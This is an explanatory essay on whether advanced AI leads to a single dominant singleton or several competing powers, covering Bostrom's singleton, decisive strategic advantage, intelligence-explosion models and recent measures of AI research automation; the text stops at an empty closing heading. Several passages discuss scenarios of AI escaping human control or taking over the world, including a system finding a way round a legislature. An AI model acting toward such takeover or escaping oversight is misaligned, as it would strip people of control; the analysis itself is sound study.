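# Will Advanced AI Lead to One Dominant Superintelligence or to Many Competing Powers?

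## General intelligence, superintelligence and the singleton

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. There is no consensus on how either would change the distribution of power. Some people expect the first developer of general AI to outpace everyone else and end up controlling the world economy, or the world itself. The extreme case is called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off every threat to its supremacy. Others expect several independent powers (states, firms or AI systems) to remain able to check one another, a future that much of the literature calls multipolar.

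The two camps tend to treat several separate questions as one: how capable machines will become, how far ahead the leader will get, who will earn the money, and who will be able to overrule whom. Someone can expect extremely capable machines and still be unsure about the other three.

### The claim at its strongest

The strongest form of the claim is that a lead of a single day would be enough. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, heard something close to it from current and former staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When he raised ordinary business worries, such as high variable costs and the risk that rival products become interchangeable, they replied that none of it mattered because OpenAI would be the first to reach AGI. Smith thinks such replies rest on a belief that a system far beyond human comprehension will appear suddenly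 and either make corporate competition irrelevant or win it for its creator, after which the company and its machine will control the Earth's economic resources. He compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies belief in God even at poor odds, and he doubts that OpenAI's big investors are counting on this outcome.

Smith is a critic reporting private conversations, and the mocking phrase "machine god" is his own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) described a more sober version over twenty years earlier, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. The future may then reflect that group's values and nobody else's, but this depends heavily on the system arising suddenly and becoming powerful enough to take over the world.

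The term "AGI" adds to the confusion. Smith finds that most people in the industry mean either AI that beats humans at most or all reasoning tasks, or AI that replaces most human jobs. He expects AI to reach that level of reasoning at some point, but finds the loss of most jobs harder to predict because it depends on complicated economics. Other people, especially those with a long history in the field, use "AGI" to mean an autonomous, godlike superintelligence. In that sense, "whoever gets AGI first wins" is close to true by definition, but it implies very little about a system that merely reasons better than people.

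Broken into parts, the claim has four steps:

1. General AI becomes superintelligence by itself. The proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the expectation plainly: AI learns to write its own code, and each model then builds a better one. How strongly such a loop feeds itself depends on the returns to research, written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The loop may also hit a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits total output however abundant the other inputs become. Compute, the hardware and processing that developers need to train and run AI, is an obvious candidate.

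2. The first developer's lead becomes too large to close. Diffusion works against this step: technology spreads from its first developer to others by imitation, sale, leaks, theft or independent discovery. Some developers speed diffusion up by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish so that anyone with enough compute can run them. A lead in technology and other resources large enough to make complete world domination possible is a decisive strategic advantage.

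3. The developer turns its lead into most of the world's income. For this the early economic lead has to feed on itself. The research organisation RAND uses the term decisive economic advantage for a regime in which feedback widens such a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The developer also has to keep the proceeds. Value capture is the share of the benefit from a technology that its supplier keeps as profit, and it can be small even when the benefit is huge.

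4. The developer turns income and capability into control that nobody can challenge. Only at this point does a singleton exist.

The claim requires all four steps, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely step. If each step had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, for example, the probability of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Such figures are guesses, and they depend on each other, since an extreme enough version of step one would make all the later steps more likely. The four steps also describe only the commercial route to a singleton. An army with a decisive strategic advantage could skip step three, so a singleton could still emerge even if the firm failed to get rich.

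### Bostrom's concept of a singleton

The term "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applied it to a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it.

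Very different arrangements could be singletons, including a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would an "upload", a human mind running on a computer, that enhanced itself to superintelligence and took over. Some of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. For example, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, he would count the values and the people who hold them as an agency in his broad sense.

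Bostrom's oddest example of a singleton is a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people adopt the code and can check who else has, outsiders are at a disadvantage, so they join out of self-interest and the code becomes universal. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term "singleton" has a similar condition, that humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent.

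A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. A machine singleton might do little beyond keeping the peace and be almost undetectable in daily life. Busy markets and dozens of competing AI systems would therefore not prove that a world had many independent powers, because they might all operate only because a singleton allowed it. To tell the two futures apart, an observer would need to know whether anyone could successfully defy the highest authority.

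The term "singleton" covers both a dictator and a universally shared ethic, which have little in common politically, so a prediction of a singleton is much easier to fulfil than a prediction of either one. Bostrom groups them because every singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but restraint by one party alone achieves little.

He names four such problems. Arms races are dangerous, and expensive even when no war follows. A race to colonise space could use up the resources there, as the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts for a world without a singleton. A single state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Evolutionary competition might also push civilisation towards a future that nobody values.

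Bostrom had made the evolutionary argument in *Existential Risks*. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be fast. Those that spent resources on "hobbies", his word for unproductive activities that people happen to care about, would lose out to those that did not. A society could offset the non-hobbyists' advantage by taxing them, but a rival society without the tax would outcompete it, so only a single agent at the highest level could sustain the policy.

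Bostrom proposes a singleton as a remedy for extreme inequality, but a singleton could also cause it. He grants that a privileged group with a decisive advantage might itself become the singleton, but argues that an order set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. The claim that a singleton would prevent a takeover therefore depends on which singleton is meant and who sets it up.

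The main disadvantage of a singleton is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation, not just one country. Today, outside pressures can correct a state with a disastrous economic system. Competitors overtake it, neighbours may invade or intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology enters, and reformers can cite the success of other societies. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, though a good one might deliberately keep a diversity of societies within itself to reduce the risk. Bostrom also mentions extra layers of bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while others can still resist. Trying to prevent one could also be dangerous.

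The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not. His first reason is that political organisation has grown in scale, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international bodies, and extrapolating this trend leads to a singleton. He adds that better surveillance, lie detection, mind control, communications and AI might make a singleton easier to build, though he concedes that cryptography might make a centralised one harder. A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) might give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow as coordination problems become more pressing, particularly after a catastrophe, just as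 the League of Nations and the United Nations were created after the two world wars. Finally, a singleton with good enough security technology might last for ever.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The historical trend has produced larger states and more international bodies, but nothing with the two powers in the definition. The United Nations, for example, cannot tax its members or overrule the strongest of them. This suggests that the institutions that resulted from two world wars left the great powers independent.

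The case for the singleton hypothesis probably rests largely on the assumption that singletons are permanent and on the word "eventually". Suppose that a plural world has a 5% chance per century of turning into a singleton, and that singletons never dissolve. The chance that the world is still plural after fourteen centuries is 0.95 to the fourteenth power, or about 49%. Over enough time, any constant risk makes a singleton almost certain. The argument fails if the risk shrinks quickly enough, for instance if people scatter beyond the reach of any one authority, or if singletons sometimes collapse. Even if the argument holds, it doesn't show when a singleton would form or whether a company would control it, so someone can accept the hypothesis and still think it very unlikely that an AI firm will run the world in this century.

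### What a system can do, and who can overrule whom

The term "general intelligence" describes what a system can do, whereas "singleton" describes who can overrule whom. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a related distinction in their essay on AI as "normal technology", which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. They want to replace the imprecise word "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power, and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is advanced. Four cases show how much capability and power can differ.

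General AI can change nearly every job without creating a singleton, a single power able to overrule everyone else. For example, five companies might have systems that can do nearly all cognitive work, each about as good as the others. They would sell access to anyone who pays, and the states in which they operate would keep their armies, courts and tax offices. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website about how an AI transition might unfold, gives one reason this could happen. If the most profitable use of a new algorithm is to sell it at once, or to rent out the AI that runs it, then rivals with money can buy most of what the leader has.

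A singleton without AI is just as easy to imagine. A world republic with the only army and the only power to tax would be one, even if it had no computers. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* gives a darker example, in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect its government from insurrection. The technology would be new, but the rulers would be ordinary people. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in his later book on the subject, says that a patient, well-coordinated singleton with no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. This argument depends mostly on the absence of opponents.

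In the third case, superintelligence exists, but most of the benefit goes to the people who use it. Suppose a system does work that is worth $100 to a customer and costs $4 to run. If several rivals offer something about as good, competition might hold the price at $5. The customer then gains $95 and the developer $1, so the developer captures about 1% of the value. These numbers are invented, but the split depends on the number of rivals, not on how intelligent the system is. Greater intelligence raises the customer's gain as readily as the developer's.

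Finally, even a developer that became by far the richest firm in history would lack both of the powers in Bostrom's definition if a legislature could still tax it, break it up or seize its data centres. KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online discussion of decisive strategic advantage with *Superintelligence 7*. In that discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have many of its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions.

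In the same discussion, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the atomic bomb. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace found domination by the United States plausible, but said it would have been hard for any small group involved in the project to take that position for itself. This is counterfactual history from a comment thread, but her remark points to a gap in the commercial claim, because the people who build a decisive technology may not be the ones who get to use it.

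These cases show that capability and power are different things, but a serious objection to relying on them is that the two can still go together. Bostrom thought that an upload with enormous intellectual superiority, in a world where everyone else remained at roughly human level, might well have correspondingly great power, because it could rapidly invent new technologies. On that view, the legislature in the fourth case keeps its authority only until the firm's system finds a way round it. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that capability converts into power so easily. The definitions cannot settle this, but they do point to the importance of relative capability, because the upload's advantage in Bostrom's scenario is its lead over everyone else, including anyone who might have had a machine of their own.

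Each concept therefore supports only some predictions. From the arrival of general AI, one can infer a good deal about which tasks machines could take over, but nothing about how many organisations would own such machines, what they would charge or which laws would bind them. Superintelligence implies that a machine is far more intelligent than people, but not that it is far more intelligent than other machines, which is what matters for supremacy over rivals who also have machines. If a singleton exists, one can expect that global coordination problems have become solvable and that no one outside it can correct it, but one cannot infer whether its rulers are kind or human, or whether wealth is equal.

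A decisive strategic advantage is what would let an actor turn capability into rule, and how much capability that takes depends on what the rest of the world has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Several powers that can each destroy the world are not a singleton, because none of them can make the others obey.

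### Speed and concentration

The speed of the transition to advanced AI is a separate question from whether it produces a singleton or plurality, though the two are connected. People often assume that a fast transition leads to a singleton and a slow one to plurality.

A slow transition can end in concentration. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 50% a year while the other grows by 30%, the faster firm will be about ten times as large after sixteen years, without either making a sudden jump. *Paths to singleton* describes how such a gap might open and persist. Each project keeps its best advances to itself, so rivals cannot buy them. At some point the leader stops maximising its income and puts all of its AI's output into improving the AI. If that investment keeps yielding more than any alternative, and if returns rise with intelligence, the lead may become insurmountable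 even though progress was smooth throughout. Several of Bostrom's routes to a singleton are slower still, such as a gradual convergence of values or a long growth in support for world institutions.

A fast transition can also leave power spread out. If a capability doubles every *D* months and a rival runs *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L/D*. That factor is about 1.4 if capability doubles every month and the rival is two weeks behind, and also if capability doubles every year and the rival is six months behind. So a fast transition among close rivals can produce the same relative gap as a slow one among rivals who are further apart.

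The formula is an idealisation, since nobody has a scale on which capability doubles so neatly, but it shows why speed still matters. If the delay stays at six months and capability doubles every month, the factor becomes 64. Christiano's view in the discussion that KatjaGrace opened rests on roughly this consideration. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Others think a gradual transition could be enough. The reading list in *Decisive strategic advantage* includes a 2019 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo whose title asserts that a soft (gradual) takeoff can still lead to such an advantage. Both positions depend on how long the follower lags behind the leader, which speed alone does not determine.

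### How the ideas became joined

The idea of an intelligence explosion is several decades older than that of the singleton. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This well-known passage does not discuss competing owners, markets or states. Only the condition about docility touches on power,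 and *Paths to singleton* omits it when quoting him.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up that half-sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that a machine of Good's kind would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected greater-than-human minds shortly after human-level ones, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. This is the first step of the modern claim, with a loss of human control added, but it does not include a single winner. Vinge thought prohibition was hopeless because there were many competitors, so a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He imagined that the world afterwards would contain many machine minds of differing ability.

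*Existential Risks* discussed both sudden takeover and the singleton but did not quite connect them. Bostrom used the word "singleton" in the appendix, where he presented it as the remedy for evolutionary competition and gave a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples. He did not use it in his passages on sudden takeover by an upload or by the owners of the first superintelligence. By 2005 he had linked the two ideas, but he then treated a decisive lead in AI as one of several routes to a singleton, alongside nanotechnology and political agreement.

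Writers who tried to make the argument for an explosion more rigorous mostly stayed with step one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion* that human-level AI, if people create it, has a "good chance" of leading to vastly superhuman AI. They said an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value and a controlled one could benefit humanity enormously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, started from Good's paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and recast it as a question about how quickly a mind's abilities grow when it reinvests them in improving itself.

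Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the full chain. The first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, which would put it in a position to form a singleton. Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can simply assume the singleton would share human values. His wording is cautious. He leaves step two open by writing "might", and a system in a position to form a singleton has not yet formed one. He also omits step three, because his route goes from technical lead to control without passing through the market.

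Later usage was often less careful. *Paths to singleton* defines a singleton as a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. This definition excludes the world republic, the dictatorship and the moral code, along with any other singleton without AI, though the essay leaves open whether such an agent will arise. The third sense of "AGI" that Smith describes merges the concepts even further, because it includes the conquest of the world economy in a term for what a machine can do.

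## Whether general AI turns into superintelligence by itself

Most of the research at an AI company is cognitive work. Its staff read papers, think of changes to a training method, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. A general AI could by definition do most or all of this, and the company could run many copies at once. The copies would find improvements faster than the human staff had, and those improvements would make the next system a better researcher. If each round also took less time than the one before, a system that began level with human researchers would soon be far beyond them. This is the argument for an intelligence explosion, and most of the disagreement is about whether the rounds would keep getting shorter.

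Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this doesn't follow. A machine might design a successor that is only slightly better, or take longer to find a better design, because the easy improvements have already been made. The outcome depends on whether the machines' research ability improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

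The phrase "recursive self-improvement" obscures the same gap because people use it differently. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do and employs two of that paper's authors, lists several uses in a note about the paper (METR, 2026). Some people apply the phrase to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to AI that improves itself with no human involvement. In the loosest sense, it is already happening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use narrower terms. They call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. They call acceleration self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up even when no outside input, such as staff or training compute, is growing. General AI would have to produce self-sustaining acceleration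 to become superintelligent by itself, and automatable research doesn't guarantee that.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this for weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or hours while everyone else's stayed roughly where it was.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years, with roughly a threefold increase in size and no redesign from scratch, and the difference in what the two species can do is enormous. To him this suggested that improving a mind need not bring diminishing returns. Writing, science and computers gave people better material and tools to think with, but people had never been able to use these gains to improve the brain itself.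 An AI could use its gains to rewrite the system that does its thinking.

He also thought it would be a strange coincidence if AI improved smoothly at a pace people could follow, because that would need returns of almost exactly the right size. Once gains feed back into the whole system, he expected each round of improvement to yield either less than the one before, so that progress slows to almost nothing, or more, so that it keeps accelerating.

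Hanson objected to the idea that one team would get there alone, not to the speed. In an essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that year, he observed that world economic growth had sped up enormously twice, with farming and then with industry, and that a third jump of similar size would have the economy doubling every week to every month. But he thought a capable system depends on a very large number of separate improvements, most of them small and most made by others. He therefore expected a team that buys, copies and trades improvements to beat one that relies on its own, so everybody's systems should improve more or less together.

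Hanson and Yudkowsky tested their theories on Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built the mouse and early hypertext partly to make its own engineers more productive, so that they could build even better tools. Hanson asked why this self-improvement loop hadn't put Engelbart's team far ahead of the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was too weak, because the tools helped with a small part of the job and unimproved human brains did the rest. This seems right, but it leaves open how much of the work the tools must take over before the loop runs away, and nobody in 2008 had a way to measure that.

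Later rounds of the debate changed little. In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson still thought of intelligence as a collection of many abilities rather than a single quantity that a machine could increase. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and within three days surpassed an earlier version that had beaten a champion. Hanson thought that success at one board game was weak evidence about general intelligence. Language models arguably support each view in part. The basic recipe for building them is short and general, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but they need to learn from an immense amount of human writing, which seems closer to Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content.

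*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that retains the idea of a local jump. Its adherents hold that once AI does the research, progress compounds and any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. Whether the gap grows may depend partly on rivals, but it also requires AI-driven research to keep speeding up.

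### The mathematics of the loop

Software efficiency here means how much useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips, so doubling it is as good as running twice as many copies. If the returns to research are *r*, efficiency is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power *r*.

To double software efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. If AI does the research at a rate proportional to software efficiency, research also proceeds twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

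Suppose *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last, but that research happens twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. Because the times keep shrinking by this ratio, an infinite number of doublings would take only about 9 times as long as the first. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.69 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, also puts the threshold at 1.

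The formula rests on some strong assumptions:

- Compute stays fixed. This is pessimistic, since companies keep buying chips.
- *r* stays constant, although the easiest improvements tend to go first.
- There is no physical ceiling. In reality nobody will ever get expert-level thought out of a pocket calculator.
- Twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drop the last of these. They estimate that doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and have to share the same chips for their experiments. If *p* is that exponent, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, and the simpler formula is the case where *p* is 1. Whether progress speeds up still depends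 on whether *r* is above 1, but *p* has a large effect on how sharply it does. Times in the table are in units of the first doubling. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, would take 10 units at a steady pace.

| *r* | *p* | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 8.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.35 | 53 |

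With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 1.2, the infinite series of doublings takes about 29 times as long as the first doubling, compared with 9 times when *p* is 1. Yudkowsky's point about coincidence also looks weaker. When *p* is 1, small differences in returns soon separate a runaway from a fizzle. But if *p* is 0.3, a thousandfold gain takes less than twice as long with returns of 0.7 as with returns of 1.2, so a fairly wide range of returns would produce growth that neither runs away nor fizzles.

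### Estimates of the returns

In Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the number of researchers has been growing. They find that software has probably been improving faster, which puts *r* above 1. They think the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it, because better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs.

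Davidson and Houlden's later median estimate of *r* is 1.2. They start with 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for computer vision, where they think the data are best. This is the only direct measurement of *r* in their calculation. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to about 4 to account for the improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick up the easy gains that appear at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures.

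Any of these adjustments could be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for example, is a compromise between toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. With everything else unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would lower the final answer to about 1.0, the dividing line, while 2.5 would give about 1.5. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose testing such assumptions directly, for instance by giving research teams randomised compute budgets.

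Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the estimate of *r* is rough. They give it a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either way, and treat equal ratios within that range as equally likely. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is why they say progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate. That figure expresses their uncertainty about *r* and is not a measured frequency.

Besides *r*, their forecast depends on how much AI would speed up software progress at first. They start from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times the labour, but their median guess is that software progress would initially be only 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. One of their sources is a survey of just five AI researchers, whose answers for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times faster.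 They assume software has been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the next doubling to about eleven days.

In the near term, this initial jump matters more than whether *r* is above 1. If *p* is 0.3 and *r* stays constant, ten doublings that start at eleven days take a little over three months when *r* is 1.2 and about six months when *r* is 0.7. Software improves a thousandfold within about half a year in both cases, even though progress slows throughout in the second. An *r* slightly below 1 is therefore not much reassurance for someone worried about the speed of change.

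The full model also has a ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden place at 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates, and *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. Starting from 1.2, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, so the model produces a burst of progress that then slows down. They put about 60% on more than three years of AI progress fitting into one year, and about 20% on more than ten. Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years. Such a burst would be slower than Bostrom's transitions of days or weeks, and much slower than the explosion lasting seconds that Yudkowsky allowed for in his 2013 paper. It would be faster than Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect, since they doubt that it could improve algorithms more than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much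 faith in its specific numbers.

### How much AI research AI does now

All of this describes a company that has already automated its research, and public benchmarks may not show how close companies are to that point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in *When AI builds itself* that these benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also worry, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that benchmark scores may not reflect automation in practice. The useful evidence has to come from inside the companies, which choose what to publish.

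Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most direct measurement so far of how much AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates on large portions of a task, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the rating, so outsiders can't easily check it.

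The rise is steep, but the index measures a share of work, which is a poor measure of speed. Suppose the 26% refers to working time, tasks follow one another, and Claude does its part instantly. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At a 90% share, the same calculation gives a factor of 10. This is why the last few tasks to automate matter so much, and why Yudkowsky could dismiss Engelbart's loop. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

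OpenAI's evidence is of a similar kind. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. A chart in the company's report, highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to a stronger model. This spending shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but it still measures an input to research rather than the output.

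Evidence on output is thinner. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of one of Anthropic's risk reports, also refers to METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. When METR measured experienced programmers in 2025, it found that AI had made them slower.

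The pattern of strengths and weaknesses may be more informative than the averages. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, against 50% for the 2025 models. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) likens a research agent to a robot in an orchard that helps a great deal with the low-hanging fruit. A developer that uses such an agent will see rapid improvements at first, which could easily look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

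If AI were already speeding up research a lot, AI progress should be accelerating, but so far it hasn't clearly done so. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Mythos Preview did score above Anthropic's own version of the trend. Anthropic estimates that growth rose to between 1.9 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which model release it treats as the start of the faster growth. An estimate that depends so heavily on the starting point is weak evidence of a lasting change. Anthropic also reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

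The straight line isn't conclusive either. Most of the rise in Claude's share of the work happened in the last few months the line covers, and better research takes time to produce a better released model. On the other hand, staff numbers and computing hardware have both been growing about threefold a year, and AI help came on top of that. If all of this only kept the pace steady, the problems must have been getting harder quite quickly.

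### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Even a clear acceleration in AI progress would not show what caused it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number", similar to the one used for diseases, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles, and below 1 its effect dies away. In the simplest version of the model, raising the basic productivity of research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Reasoning models may be an example. Epoch AI's index rises by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning, but a better method can explain the faster rise with reasoning models without any feedback loop. The reproduction number also does not have to cross 1 at any particular level of capability.

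Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself today. In their model, it does so if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency must then at least double research effort. Because doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

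To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave engineers no help when the first model was released and made them four times as productive by the time of the second, each point raised productivity by about 9%. For each point to add 15%, engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

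This is the best attempt at the calculation so far, but fairly small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. The 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8, the gain would have been about 19% per point, well over the threshold. The return of 1 is based on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which covers only the first and largest stage of training. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the entire process. Using that figure, with the growth of inputs unchanged, raises the return to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average, so the loop would already be sustaining itself.

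Three other corrections go the opposite way and make the loop look weaker. A twofold productivity gain, the top of METR's survey range, is worth only about 4% a point. Engineers' labour is only one ingredient of research, so research effort rises by less than their productivity does. And inputs have probably been growing faster than threefold lately, since OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. On balance, "not yet" seems more likely than not, but with low confidence. In their note, the two METR researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

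Forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute (hardware and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His estimate is compatible with either of the others, because a system might build its successor unaided without doing so any faster.

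### What "by itself" would require

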